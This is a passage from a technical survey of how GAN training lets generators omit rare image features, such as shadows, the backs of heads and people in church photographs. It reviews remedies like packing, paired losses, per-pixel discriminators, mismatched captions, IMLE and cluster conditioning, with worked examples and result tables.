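The generator's design was the same in every row, so it had been able to find the objects all along. This is strong evidence that the training signal caused the omission. Good results on squares required both the unrelated image and the empty border. With the border alone, the best score was 51.4, but all ten runs later collapsed.

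The remaining measures mattered less. Blurring added three stable runs on the solids in each of the three comparisons that tested it, and this consistency is more convincing than any one of the differences. The random composites improved the score on squares and slightly lowered it on solids. On more realistic pictures of chairs against cluttered backgrounds, the best reported score was only 40.3, so preventing shortcuts did not solve the whole problem.

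*OSOR* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related shortcut in a one-step diffusion model that removes objects from photographs. The user marks the object, but the mark often misses its shadow or reflection, so the model predicts which area to change and blends new content into the photograph there. If the training loss covered only the predicted area, the model could lower the loss by predicting a smaller area.

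Suppose an object covers 80% of the area that needs changing and its shadow covers 20%. The model restores the background with an average error of 0.05 behind the object and 0.10 under the shadow, so the error over the whole area is 0.06. If the model left the shadow alone and the loss covered only the predicted area, the error would fall to 0.05. If the loss instead covered a fixed area that included the shadow, and the untouched shadow differed from the correct background by 0.30, the error would rise to 0.10.

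Zhou and colleagues therefore calculate the adversarial and reconstruction losses over a fixed area that includes both the object and its visible effects. They derive this area from pairs of images with and without the object, and they train the predicted area directly to match it. Arandjelović and Zisserman could not do this because their task was to find the right area without labels.

On one benchmark, this stage of training improved FID from 59.8 to 35.6 when the mark covered only the object, and from 50.1 to 35.7 when it also covered the object's effects. The larger gain with the incomplete mark suggests that the model learned to find shadows for itself. But the earlier version did not predict an area, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from fixing the judged area.

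### The back of the head

A 3D-aware GAN generates a model of a head, and a renderer draws it from a chosen camera position for the discriminator to judge. Most photographs in the FFHQ dataset were taken within 60 degrees of the front, so a discriminator trained on them does not check the back of the head. EG3D, a widely used 3D-aware GAN, produces convincing faces when trained on such photographs, but the result is more like a relief attached to a wall than a complete head.

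*PanoHead* (An, Xu and colleagues, 2023) added about 19,000 photographs from the side and back to FFHQ's 70,000. EG3D needed these extra views to produce heads that could turn all the way round, but after training on the combined set it still often put a mirrored copy of the face on the back of the head. In some examples the back was hollow.

An and colleagues traced the mirrored face to the generator. EG3D stores a head's features on three flat planes at right angles. A point on the face and a point in the hair directly behind it project to the same place on one plane, so they share the features stored there. Their features on the other two planes could in principle differ, but often don't when training includes few back views. PanoHead replaces each plane with three parallel layers, which gives the front and back largely separate features.

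PanoHead also has a separate generator for the background, and its discriminator receives a mask showing which pixels belong to the head. This lets the discriminator check the head's outline as well as its appearance. Photographs from behind have no facial landmarks to align them by, so PanoHead learns small corrections to the camera position during training. Without these corrections, its heads had a dent in the back.

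| Version, all trained on the combined photographs | FID from the back | FID from the front |
|---|---|---|
| EG3D | 50.4 | 6.6 |
| With separate background and mask | 44.1 | 5.0 |
| With layered planes as well | 44.0 | 5.5 |
| With camera corrections as well | 40.9 | 5.4 |

The background and mask improved the FID score for back views the most. Layered planes hardly changed the score, although the mirrored face disappears in the published examples, so FID seems to be a poor measure of this fault. Even the complete system did much worse from the back than from the front.

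The usual evaluation would have missed this gap. These generators take a camera position as input, and the standard FID is computed on heads rendered from that same position. EG3D scored 6.2 on this test. An and colleagues got the score of 50.4 by giving the generator a front position and then rendering the head from behind.

*SphereHead* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) identified a second kind of false face. Its identity and expression differed from those of the face in front, so the shared planes could not explain it. The discriminator receives the camera position along with each image and could check whether the two match, but the paper argues that it mostly judges image quality. Its training examples never include a real photograph with the wrong camera position labelled as fake. A well-drawn face on the back of a head can therefore score better than badly drawn hair.

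Li, Chen and colleagues therefore created mismatched examples by shuffling the camera positions among real photographs, and trained the discriminator to give them low scores. In theory, an optimal discriminator wouldn't need these examples. No real photograph taken from behind shows a face, so it would already give such an image the lowest possible score. The examples make sense only for a discriminator that is far from optimal. The researchers report significantly fewer false faces, but they also replaced the flat planes with spherical ones, which prevents mirrored faces without any help from the discriminator.

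*Condition Matters in Full-head 3D GANs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that heads still looked worse from camera positions other than the one given to the generator. During training, the renderer often uses that same position, so the discriminator checks each head disproportionately often from one side. EG3D reduces this bias by replacing the generator's camera position with a random one half the time, and PanoHead does so 70% of the time. When Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced it every time, which makes the input useless, training typically collapsed within a million images.

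They replaced the camera position with features from a front view of the person, which stay the same whichever side the renderer draws. This required many views of each person, so they used FLUX.1 Kontext, an image-editing model, to generate the missing ones. From about 350,000 real photographs, they produced 11.2 million images with a balanced range of views.

| Generator's extra input, same training images | FID from the given view | FID from random views |
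|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 9.67 | 13.82 |
| Features of the current view | 8.63 | 46.24 |
| Features of the front view | – | 4.45 |
| Features of the front view, with mismatched pairs | – | 3.67 |

In the first row, the discriminator had plenty of examples from every side, yet the heads still looked worse from other views, so balanced photographs alone did not remove the bias. Changing the generator's input reduced the FID for random views by about two thirds. The mismatched pairs in the last row extend SphereHead's method by shuffling the front-view features as well as the camera positions, and the row shows their effect separately from any change to the planes.

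False faces still appeared late in training, even with balanced images. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute them to hats and complicated hairstyles that the generator struggled to draw. It produced patches of floating colour, which then developed into faces that the discriminator accepted more readily. The mismatched pairs suppressed these faces but can't directly teach the generator to draw a difficult hairstyle.

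The synthetic views could also introduce new omissions. If FLUX.1 Kontext rarely draws a certain hairstyle from behind, the 3D generator will have few examples of that view to learn from. FLUX.1 Kontext's views of one person are also sometimes inconsistent, though Li, Zhang and colleagues found that this did not hinder training. They argue that the generator avoids learning most of the faulty images because no consistent 3D head can reproduce them. The same tendency could also make the generator omit a real hairstyle that is rare and hard enough to model.

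## Trials of training changes that make the discriminator check more

Mismatched camera positions correct a fault that someone has already found. Researchers have also tried to widen the discriminator's checks without knowing in advance what is missing. They have shown it several images at once, compared real and generated images in pairs, or made it judge each image in more detail. Judging several images together has increased the number of modes the most, but hardly any of these trials counted missing objects in photographs.

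### Statistics over a batch

Salimans and colleagues' remedy for the discriminator's one-image-at-a-time view was minibatch discrimination. An added layer tells the discriminator how close each image is to the others in its batch. It multiplies the features of image $i$ by learned weights to get several short vectors $M_{i,b}$, and computes

$$o_b(x_i)=\sum_{j\neq i} e^{-\|M_{i,b}-M_{j,b}\|_1}$$

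An identical image adds 1 to this sum, and an image whose vector differs by 3 adds 0.05. If a collapsed generator makes 64 identical images, each gets a value of 63. In a batch of 64 real photographs that typically differ by 3, each gets about 3. The discriminator receives each image's value along with its features. Real and generated images are in separate batches, so the discriminator can learn that a high value indicates a generated image.

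In *PacGAN*, Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017) used minibatch discrimination as a baseline for their own method, with mixed results. On a grid of 25 clusters, it raised the average number of modes the generator reproduced from 17.3 to 23.8. On a ring of eight clusters, the average fell from 6.3 to 4.3, and in two of the ten runs the generator reproduced none. On StackedMNIST, it fell from 79 to 25, although the extra layer had increased the discriminator from 4.3 million parameters to 48 million. They used a standard implementation, so more careful tuning might have helped.

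Progressive GAN uses a simpler version of minibatch discrimination called minibatch standard deviation. It computes each feature's standard deviation across the batch at each position, averages these into one number, and passes it to the discriminator's last layers. StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 kept this layer. Huang and colleagues cite the original StackedMNIST result, in which the layer raised the number of modes only from 857 to 881 and hardly changed how evenly the generator produced them.

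The averaging makes this a very weak check for missing objects. Suppose 30% of church photographs contain people, and one feature returns 1 for people and 0 otherwise. Its standard deviation is 0.46 across the photographs and 0 across images from a generator that leaves people out. If the layer has 512 features at each of 16 positions, that difference changes the average by 0.00006.

### Packing several images into one input

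Lin and colleagues' method, packing, gives the discriminator $m$ images as a single input, all real or all generated, and asks for one score. The loss for the discriminator is otherwise the usual one:

$$-\log D(x_1,\dots,x_m)-\log\big(1-D(G(z_1),\dots,G(z_m))\big)$$

For image networks, packing means stacking the images as extra colour channels. Only the first layer grows, and the generator stays the same.

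An example adapted from *PacGAN* shows why this exposes a missing mode. Suppose 20% of church photographs contain people and 50% were taken in the evening. One generator leaves people out but is otherwise perfect. Another omits nothing, but 70% of its images are evening scenes. The table gives the total variation distance between each generator's output and the photographs. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of inputs.

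| Images judged together | Generator that omits people | Generator with too many evening scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

In an example where 20% of real photographs contain people and 50% show evening scenes, one generator never produces people and another produces evening scenes 70% of the time. A discriminator that sees single images can't rank one generator above the other, since the best possible one would classify 60% of images correctly in either case. When the discriminator sees two photographs at a time, 36% of real pairs include people, but none of the first generator's pairs do. The second generator produces two evening scenes in 49% of its pairs, compared with 25% of real pairs, a difference of 24 percentage points. Packing images in pairs therefore penalises omitting people more than producing too many evening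 scenes.

Lin and colleagues define this kind of omission as $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ mode collapse, in which some set of images makes up at least $\delta$ of the real data and at most $\varepsilon$ of the generated data. The set can contain any images, not only a cluster or images of one object. In the example, $\delta$ is 0.2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0. They proved that if the total variation distance between real and generated data is $\tau$ for single images, it is at most $1-(1-\tau)^m$ for packs of $m$. A generator that omits something and is otherwise perfect reaches this maximum. The proof assumes an optimal discriminator and uses total variation distance because it is easier to analyse than the Jensen–Shannon divergence of an ordinary GAN.

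However, a generator that draws something unreal reaches the same maximum. We can apply this to the earlier generator that can't draw people, with people in 30% of the photographs. It has to choose between omitting them and drawing smears, and the Jensen–Shannon divergences are:

| Images judged together | People omitted | Smeared figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.117 | 0.208 |
| 2 | 0.221 | 0.354 |
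| 4 | 0.388 | 0.527 |

Packing raises the penalties for omitting a feature and for drawing it badly, but the penalty for omission remains smaller. Packing should therefore help when the generator can learn to draw the missing feature, and do little when it can't.

### Results with packing

On StackedMNIST, an ordinary DCGAN covered an average of 79 of the 1,000 modes. When the discriminator received packs of two, three or four images, the same design covered all 1,000 in all ten runs. It also generated the modes at nearly equal frequencies, with a KL divergence of about 0.06, compared with 4.50 for the ordinary DCGAN. Packs of four added only 14,400 parameters to the discriminator's 4.3 million.

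The gain was smaller when Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment by Metz and colleagues with tiny discriminators:

| StackedMNIST test | Ordinary | Minibatch discrimination | Packs of 2 | Packs of 3 | Packs of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger DCGAN | 79 | 25 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Discriminator half the generator's size | 488 | 837 | 841 | 867 | 820 |
| Discriminator a quarter of its size | 79 | 264 | 485 | 601 | 667 |

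A discriminator that sees several images still needs enough capacity to compare them. In the last row, even the discriminator for packs of four had only 747 parameters. Generators trained with packing produced more modes than Metz and colleagues had reported for ten unrolled steps (817 with the half-size discriminator and 327 with the quarter-size one). But Lin and colleagues trained for five times as long, so this doesn't show that packing is the better remedy.

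In the half-size row, a generator trained against an ordinary discriminator with fewer than 2,213 parameters produced far more modes than one trained against the 4.3-million-parameter discriminator in the row above. The two tests use different network designs and training settings, which evidently matter more than the discriminator's size.

To test whether packing helps only because it adds parameters, Lin and colleagues trained discriminators with layers of different widths on the grid of 25 clusters. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold hardly changed the results, but they improved from no packing to packs of two, three and four. Results varied widely between runs, and Lin and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

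They also ran Arora and Zhang's birthday test on celebrity faces. With the narrowest discriminator, every batch of 1,024 faces from the ordinary DCGAN contained a near-duplicate. Packs of two cut that to a third of batches, while adding only about 1,000 parameters to the discriminator. Packing reduced near-duplicates at all four widths tested. As the discriminator widened, the ordinary DCGAN's share of batches with a near-duplicate fell from 100% to 42%, rose to 86%, then fell to 65%. Arora and Zhang had found that diversity grew more regularly with discriminator size.

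StackedMNIST's modes are all equally common, but many features of photographs are rare. An object that appears in 1% of photographs appears in only 3.9% of packs of four real photographs. Each pack would need 69 photographs for at least half the packs to contain the object, and Lin and colleagues did not test packs close to that size.

### Comparing real and generated images in pairs

R3GAN, the model that Huang and colleagues introduced, uses the relativistic pairing loss. If $d$ is the discriminator's raw score, before conversion to a value between 0 and 1, the game is

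$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb E_{x,z}\Big[-\log\big(1+e^{-(d(x)-d(G(z)))}\big)\Big]$$

If a photograph scores 2 and a generated image scores 1, the value is −0.31, and scores of 12 and 11 give the same value.

Pairing changes what the loss rewards, but unlike packing, it gives the discriminator network no new information, because the network still receives one image at a time. With the ordinary loss, the discriminator can separate all photographs from all generated images with one threshold, and the generator can succeed by moving its images just past that threshold. Huang and colleagues argue that the paired loss instead keeps a boundary near each photograph, including photographs from missing modes. This is their interpretation of Sun and colleagues' proof that pairing removes the local minima where a generator repeats some images and omits others.

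R3GAN also adds two penalties on steep slopes in the discriminator's score, $R_1$ on real images and $R_2$ on generated ones:

$$R_1=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb E_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\|\nabla_x d(x)\|^2,\qquad R_2=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb E_{x\sim p_g}\|\nabla_x d(x)\|^2$$

Earlier theory links these penalties to adding noise to both sets of images. Noise makes separate modes overlap, so the penalties might also help a gradient from a missing mode reach the images the generator already makes.

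Huang and colleagues trained the same small networks on StackedMNIST with four versions of the loss:

| Loss | Modes found | KL divergence from equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, both penalties | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Ordinary, both penalties | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired, $R_1$ only | Training diverged | – |
| Ordinary, $R_1$ only | Training diverged | – |

The first two rows use the same networks and penalties, so they isolate the effect of pairing. The generator could draw all 1,000 modes but left out 307 under the ordinary loss. The last two rows show that pairing alone isn't enough. When training diverged, the discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded, and no strength of $R_1$ between 0.1 and 100 prevented this for the paired loss. Huang and colleagues report one figure for each version and no spread between runs, so we can't tell how much of the difference might be due to chance.

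The evidence from photographs is weaker. On FFHQ faces, a simplified StyleGAN2 had an FID of 12.46. Switching to the paired loss with both penalties lowered it to 11.65, and newer network designs then lowered it to 7.05, so the change of loss accounts for about 15% of the improvement. The fully trained R3GAN had a recall of 0.49, compared with 0.43 for StyleGAN2, but the two models also use different networks, so the higher recall may not come from pairing.

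The training recipe may also need substantial changes for small datasets. In *Beyond Data Scarcity*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained R3GAN on about 3,600 images of human embryos. Settings modelled on those for FFHQ gave an FID of about 259, which they reduced to 36 by changing several things, including the schedule for the penalty weight $\gamma$. For FFHQ, $\gamma$ falls from 150 to 15 during training. For the embryo images, raising it from 5 to 40 worked better. This strengthens the penalties late in training, when the discriminator is most likely to have memorised a small dataset. Pan and colleagues also trained for 750,000 images instead of 300,000, so the improvement can't be attributed to the schedule alone.

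They then used generated embryos to balance a classifier's training set. The share of real three-cell embryos that the classifier identified correctly rose from 6% to 69%. The three-cell stage is brief and therefore rare in the data, so the result suggests that the generator could draw a rare kind of image well enough to be useful. It doesn't show how often R3GAN would produce three-cell embryos unprompted, or how many varieties of them it covered.

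### Why mode counts from different papers conflict

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) obtained the opposite ranking in *RelationGAN*. On StackedMNIST, a relativistic GAN found 828 of the 1,000 modes, an ordinary GAN found 923, and their own method found all of them.

In RelationGAN, the discriminator network itself receives two images. One part of it turns each image into features, and another part merges the features and returns a relation score, which should be high for a mixed pair and low for two images from the same source. If $x_1,x_2$ are real images and $y_1,y_2$ are generated, the discriminator minimises

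$$\mathbb E\big[D(x_1,x_2)-D(x_1,y_1)+\Delta(x_2,y_1)\big]_+ +\;\mathbb E\big[D(y_1,y_2)-D(x_1,y_1)+\Delta(y_2,x_1)\big]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero and $\Delta$ is a distance between the two images. Each mixed pair must score higher than a same-source pair by at least this distance. The generator tries to lower the scores of mixed pairs and raise those of generated pairs. If nearly identical images get a low relation score, the second aim may also reward variety.

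The two experiments on the relativistic GAN differ in more than the loss, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Huang and colleagues' ranking applies to versions with both gradient penalties, and they note that the paired loss performs poorly without regularisation. Wu and colleagues took their settings and code from another paper, and they don't mention such penalties for the relativistic GAN when they describe the test.

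The same named method can also get very different counts on this test:

| Method | Lin and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 79 | 923 | 693 (both penalties) |
| WGAN-GP | 314 | 643 | 959 |
| Relativistic GAN | – | 828 | 1,000 (both penalties) |
| PacGAN | 1,000 | – | 992 |

Lin and colleagues used especially small networks for WGAN-GP, and Huang and colleagues' figures for WGAN-GP and PacGAN come from a comparison that includes models with very different designs. The ordinary GAN's count varies more than tenfold between papers, far more than the counts for the ordinary and relativistic losses differ in either experiment. A score of 828 in one paper therefore can't be usefully compared with a score of 693 in another.

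The same networks and loss can give different mode counts when the training settings change. Welfert, Otstot and colleagues (2023), in *(α_D, α_G)-GANs*, trained several GANs on StackedMNIST from 100 random starts for each combination of learning rate and training length. As the learning rate or training length increased, the ordinary GAN's coverage fell faster than that of some versions with adjusted losses. A comparison at one learning rate can therefore favour a loss that happens to suit that rate.

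Results also depend on chance. Welfert and colleagues trained a GAN with Goodfellow's original loss on a ring of eight clusters, using 200 random starts. It succeeded in 46% of the runs and failed completely in 30%. Changing the discriminator's loss to make its scores less confident raised the success rate to 87% and lowered the failure rate to 2%. Comparing one run of each version could easily have led to the wrong conclusion. Comparisons are therefore most useful when a single paper changes one part of the training and runs each version from many starts, as Lin and colleagues did for packing.

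### A score for every pixel

An ordinary discriminator's single score doesn't say which part of an image looks wrong. *A U-Net Based Discriminator for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Schönfeld, Schiele and Khoreva, 2020) keeps this score and adds a second half to the network, which returns a score for each pixel. The extra loss sums over all pixel positions $(i,j)$:

$$-\sum_{i,j}\log D_{ij}(x)-\sum_{i,j}\log\big(1-D_{ij}(G(z))\big)$$

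An ideal discriminator would gain nothing from scoring each pixel. All the pixels of an image have the same label, real or generated, so a discriminator that can take the whole image into account for each pixel does best by giving them all the same score. Any benefit must come from helping a limited discriminator learn. To help it, Schönfeld and colleagues also train the discriminator on composites that combine part of a photograph with part of a generated image. Its pixel scores then have to differ between the two parts, much as Arandjelović and Zisserman's discriminator had to predict which region the generator had pasted.

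A discriminator that scores each pixel is well suited to finding a smeared face, but a missing person leaves no wrong pixels, because the pavement where they might have stood looks ordinary. Pixel scores could therefore increase the penalty for drawing people badly but not for omitting them, and push a generator that draws people badly to draw fewer of them. One could test this by training the same generator with and without pixel scores and counting the people in its images.

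The published image scores can't show whether having the discriminator check more reduces omission. *Dynamically Masked Discriminator for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists an FID on FFHQ of 10.9 for the U-Net GAN, or 7.6 with augmentation, against 3.8 for StyleGAN2. The U-Net GAN is based on BigGAN, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the discriminator. FID also doesn't separate distortion from omission.

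### Hiding part of the evidence

Zhang and colleagues' own method temporarily hides some of the discriminator's internal features. They observed that StyleGAN2's discriminator kept responding to the same regions of a face even as the generator's errors moved elsewhere. For example, it might keep responding to hair after the generator had learned to draw hair and begun to make errors in the cheeks.

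Their procedure repeats three operations:

1. Hide random parts of some generated images or of their features, and measure how much the discriminator's response changes. The measure is the average cosine similarity between its features with and without the hidden parts.
2. If the similarity is above a threshold, assume that the discriminator is adapting too slowly. Apply a mask to one of its layers and keep that mask fixed for a period of training, so that it has to use other features.
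3. Test again, and return to the full discriminator when the similarity is low enough.

Randomly masking the discriminator's features could help when it relies on an obvious artefact to recognise generated images. Hiding the features that detect the artefact would make other differences more useful, perhaps including a shortage of people. But the mask could equally hide the features that detect people.

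| Training set | StyleGAN2 | With ordinary dropout | With the dynamic mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | 4.29 | – | 3.06 |
| Cats | 7.92 | 9.29 | 5.88 |
| Dogs | 26.31 | 28.10 | 21.24 |
| Wild animals | 3.96 | 5.06 | 3.47 |

The table gives FID. Ordinary dropout, which hides a new random selection of features at every update, made the images worse. Keeping a mask in place for longer seems to matter. On FFHQ, switching the mask on and off at fixed intervals of 8,000 images lowered FID from 3.81 to 3.36. Using the automatic test to detect when the discriminator had slowed down lowered it only a little further, to 3.30, so most of the gain came from the masking itself.

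Zhang and colleagues measured only FID and the Inception Score, another summary of image quality and variety. Their church images came from LSUN, the collection Bau and colleagues used when they found people missing from generated images. Repeating that study's segmentation count would have shown whether FID improved because the generated images included more people or just because the churches looked more realistic.

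### Borrowing a trained network's features

A discriminator learns which features to check from the GAN's own training images, but some developers give it features from a network already trained to recognise objects. *Projected GANs Converge Faster* (Sauer, Chitta and colleagues, 2021) passes every image through a frozen image classifier, mixes the resulting features, and trains several small discriminators on them at different scales. Vision-aided GAN, from *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (Kumari, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), keeps the ordinary discriminator and adds others that use the pretrained networks whose features best separate real images from generated ones.

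If $F_n$ is a frozen network and $C_n$ the small discriminator trained on its features, the generator plays the usual game against all of them:

$$\min_G\;\max_{C_1,\dots,C_N}\;\sum_n V(C_n\circ F_n,\,G)$$

Vision-aided GAN adds the ordinary $V(D,G)$ to this sum. If a frozen network already has a feature that detects people, a very small discriminator can use it to check for them. But this check covers only what the borrowed features can detect. Many of these networks learned from ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are mostly animals and objects, so a classifier trained on them may detect a missing dog more reliably than a missing pedestrian.

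FID, which compares features from a classifier trained on ImageNet, can also overstate the benefit of these changes. If the discriminator uses a classifier trained on the same photographs, the generator may learn to match those features without producing better images. Huang and colleagues raise this objection to StyleGAN-XL and other descendants of Projected GAN, citing earlier work in which such a discriminator improved FID but not human viewers' judgements.

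StyleGAN-XL's discriminator uses pretrained features and has 125 million parameters, while R3GAN's generator and discriminator have about 40 million together. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL has a slightly better FID than R3GAN (1.85 against 1.96) but lower recall (0.47 against 0.57). A larger discriminator with pretrained features did not ensure better coverage in this case. But the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the pretrained features reduced recall.

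A fairer test would be to train the same generator with and without the frozen network, then measure coverage with another network trained on different data. This matters because the generators in Schwarz and colleagues' frequency experiments could score well with a specialised discriminator without producing better images.

### Captions that don't match

In a text-to-image GAN, the discriminator receives a caption along with each image. It ordinarily trains on photographs with their own captions, labelled real, and generated images with the captions used to generate them, labelled generated. Early generated images look so poor that the discriminator can reject them without using the caption. The generator then gets no gradient towards the objects described in the caption.

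*Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (Reed, Akata and colleagues, 2016) added photographs with the wrong captions and labelled them as fakes. Image quality can't identify these examples, so the discriminator has to compare the picture with the text. For a photograph $x$, its caption $t$ and another caption $\hat t$, the discriminator maximises

$$\log D(x,t)+\tfrac12\Big[\log\big(1-D(x,\hat t)\big)+\log\big(1-D(G(z,t),t)\big)\Big]$$

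Reed and colleagues trained their models on captioned photographs of birds, flowers and everyday scenes, and compared the versions mainly by looking at samples. On birds, adding wrong captions did not produce convincing images by itself, but the results looked better when they also trained the generator on blends of two captions. They did not count how often a requested object was missing.

The method nevertheless spread. In 2017, StackGAN, which draws a small image and then enlarges it, trained its discriminators on real images with wrong captions. In 2023, GigaGAN, a much larger text-to-image model, also paired generated images with wrong captions, so that the discriminator had to check captions against both real and generated images. SphereHead and the later full-head GAN by Li, Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to camera positions. The drop in FID for the later model is the clearest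 measurement of the method's benefit.

Wrong captions can also cause an omission of their own. With the loss above, an optimal discriminator compares correctly captioned photographs with an equal mixture of generated images and wrongly captioned photographs. The generator does best when this mixture matches the correctly captioned photographs. If a feature appears in a share $p$ of the photographs that fit a caption and a share $w$ of the wrongly captioned ones, the generator should produce it in a share

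$$g=2p-w$$

Suppose 30% of all church photographs contain people, but only 10% of those captioned "a church in the snow" do. The formula gives −10% for the snow caption, so the closest the generator can get is to show no people. If 60% of the photographs with a wedding caption contain people, the generator should show people in 90% of its images for that caption. The extra check therefore makes the generator exaggerate the differences between captions.

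In practice, the discriminator is never optimal, so the effect may be weaker. But Reed and colleagues noticed something similar in their generated flower images. When the caption did not specify the petals, the basic GAN tended to produce the most varied petal shapes, while the other versions stayed closer to shapes typical of the class.

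## Trials of training changes to the generator's loss and the data

Packing, pairing and mismatched captions help only if the discriminator learns to detect what is missing. Developers can also penalise the generator directly for every photograph it fails to reproduce, give it a separate target for each part of the data, or change the data. With some of these remedies, the discriminator no longer has to detect the omission, but others still use its scores or features.

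### A charge for every uncovered photograph

In ordinary training, each generated image has to resemble some photograph, but no photograph has to resemble a generated image. Li and Malik (2018), in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, reversed the comparison. Their method (IMLE) has no discriminator. It generates a pool of $m$ images, finds the nearest one to each of the $n$ real images, and minimises the total squared distance:

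$$\mathbb E_{z_1,\dots,z_m}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\big\|G(z_j)-x_i\big\|^2\right]$$

The program keeps these matches for a number of updates, then generates a new pool and matches again.

Suppose that each image is a single number, the real images are 0, 1 and 10, and the generator produces 0, 1 and 2. Each generated image is close to a real one, so it is hard to tell from any one of them that 10 is missing. But the nearest generated image to 10 is 2, and the squared distance between them adds 64 to the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to that distance is 16, and it would be 196 if the missing image were at 100. The push towards a missing mode therefore grows with distance, whereas in a GAN it usually fades.

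Li and Malik proved that, under certain conditions, minimising this loss is equivalent to maximising likelihood. One condition is that the best model gives every training image the same probability density. The method should therefore behave roughly like forward KL in the church example, and produce smeared figures rather than leave people out.

The same preference for covering every real image can make samples less sharp. If a generator has too little capacity and can produce only one image to cover real images at 0 and 4, the loss is 16 when it copies the first and 8 when it produces 2, which resembles neither. Li and Malik used a larger network than usual for CIFAR-10 because covering every image requires more capacity. They described the samples as reasonably good but perhaps not state of the art. On handwritten digits, their model's estimated log-likelihood was 257, compared with 225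 for the original GAN, though they warned that this estimate is unreliable.

In *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018), Li and Malik argue that better-looking samples are poor evidence of progress when a model is free to ignore difficult training images. They want researchers to insist on full recall and then improve quality. That is a sensible aim, but they go too far in calling recall "guaranteed" under maximum likelihood. With a finite network, the generated image nearest to a given photograph may still be a bad match.

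The loss also depends on how the program measures the distance between images. Suppose a visitor covers 1% of a church photograph and differs from the pavement by 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Leaving the visitor out adds 0.0009 to the mean squared error, as much as making the whole picture 0.03 too bright. A fixed distance measure, like a discriminator, can therefore leave some features unchecked.

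### Inclusive GAN

An image that isn't the nearest match for any photograph adds nothing to the IMLE loss, however bad it looks. Yu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Inclusive GAN*, therefore combined the loss with a discriminator, which penalises unrealistic images. They used StyleGAN2 and added two terms to its adversarial loss:

$$L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda L_{\text{nearest}}+\beta L_{\text{between}}$$

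The second term is the nearest-image loss. The third trains the generator on points between the random inputs matched to two photographs, so that the image generated from each point resembles both photographs. This spreads the reconstruction training over more inputs.

Yu and colleagues got much better images when they replaced pixel distances with LPIPS, a distance computed from a trained network's features. With all three loss terms, the change lowered FID on celebrity faces from 32.54 to 11.56. Plain StyleGAN2 had a better FID, 9.37, but its recall was 0.730, compared with 0.849 for the LPIPS version. The LPIPS version also scored higher on precision, which measures how realistic the generated images are, so its worse FID doesn't establish that its faces were less sharp. On StackedMNIST, it found 997 modes, compared with 940 for StyleGAN2 and 908 for StyleGAN2 with packs of eight.

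Inversion with StyleGAN2 alone reproduced facial attributes less accurately when they were rare or varied a lot in appearance. The rank correlation between reconstruction error and a combined measure of rarity and variety was 0.75. Yu and colleagues then tested a version that applies the nearest-image loss only to a group the user chooses, while the discriminator still trains on the whole dataset. The table gives inversion errors for four groups, where lower is better.

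| Group and its share of faces | StyleGAN2, new faces | Inclusive GAN, new faces | Group named, new faces | Inclusive GAN, training faces | Group named, training faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses, 6% | 0.352 | 0.308 | 0.288 | 0.309 | 0.261 |
| Bald, 2% | 0.305 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.269 | 0.189 |
| Narrow eyes and heavy makeup, 4% | 0.274 | 0.248 | 0.244 | 0.246 | 0.194 |
| Bags under eyes, high cheekbones and "attractive", 4% | 0.268 | 0.241 | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.191 |

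The general version improved on StyleGAN2 by about as much for new faces as for training faces. Both used the same generator design, so the original loss had left out faces that this design could reproduce better. Naming the group reduced the errors much further on training faces but hardly at all on new faces, except for eyeglasses. Much of that extra gain therefore seems to come from copying the training photographs more closely.

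The recall results are more favourable. For new bald faces, recall rose from 0.424 with StyleGAN2 to 0.670 with the general version and 0.810 when the group was specified. This is useful support because recall was measured with a different network, whereas the inversion test measured error with LPIPS, the distance that Inclusive GAN trains on. But none of these measures shows how many generated faces are bald. The nearest-image loss requires only a good match somewhere in a large pool, so a generator could satisfy it while producing bald faces far too rarely.

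Matching adds computation. The program generates ten images for every photograph it has to cover, so 30,000 faces require 300,000 generated images each time it updates the matches, which it does every 20 passes through the data. If it only has to cover a named group that makes up 2% of the faces, it needs about 6,000. Training took 2.4 days on three graphics processors, but Yu and colleagues don't give StyleGAN2's training time for comparison.

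### A separate target for each cluster

A church without people looks plausible among all church photographs, but not in a set where every photograph shows people. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs*, used this idea without asking anyone to label the data. Their co-authors include David Bau and Jun-Yan Zhu, who had worked on the audit of missing objects. Training proceeds as follows:

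1. Run real images through the discriminator and sort them into 100 clusters by the features in its last hidden layer.
2. Choose a cluster $c$ with a probability proportional to its size, and give its number to both networks.
3. Train the discriminator to separate real images in that cluster from the generator's images for it, and train the generator to make them indistinguishable.
4. After tens of thousands of updates, cluster again with the discriminator's new features. Match each new cluster to the old one it most resembles, so that the generator's targets don't change abruptly.

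The earlier generator, which can only draw smeared figures, had a lower loss when it left people out (0.117 nats) than when it drew them (0.208 nats). If all the photographs with people are put in one cluster and all the others in a second, the discriminator can reject an empty church in the first cluster as easily as a smear. Both choices then give a loss of $0.3\ln2$, or 0.208 nats, so omission no longer has an advantage. It would regain a small one if only 90% of the photographs in the first cluster showed people.

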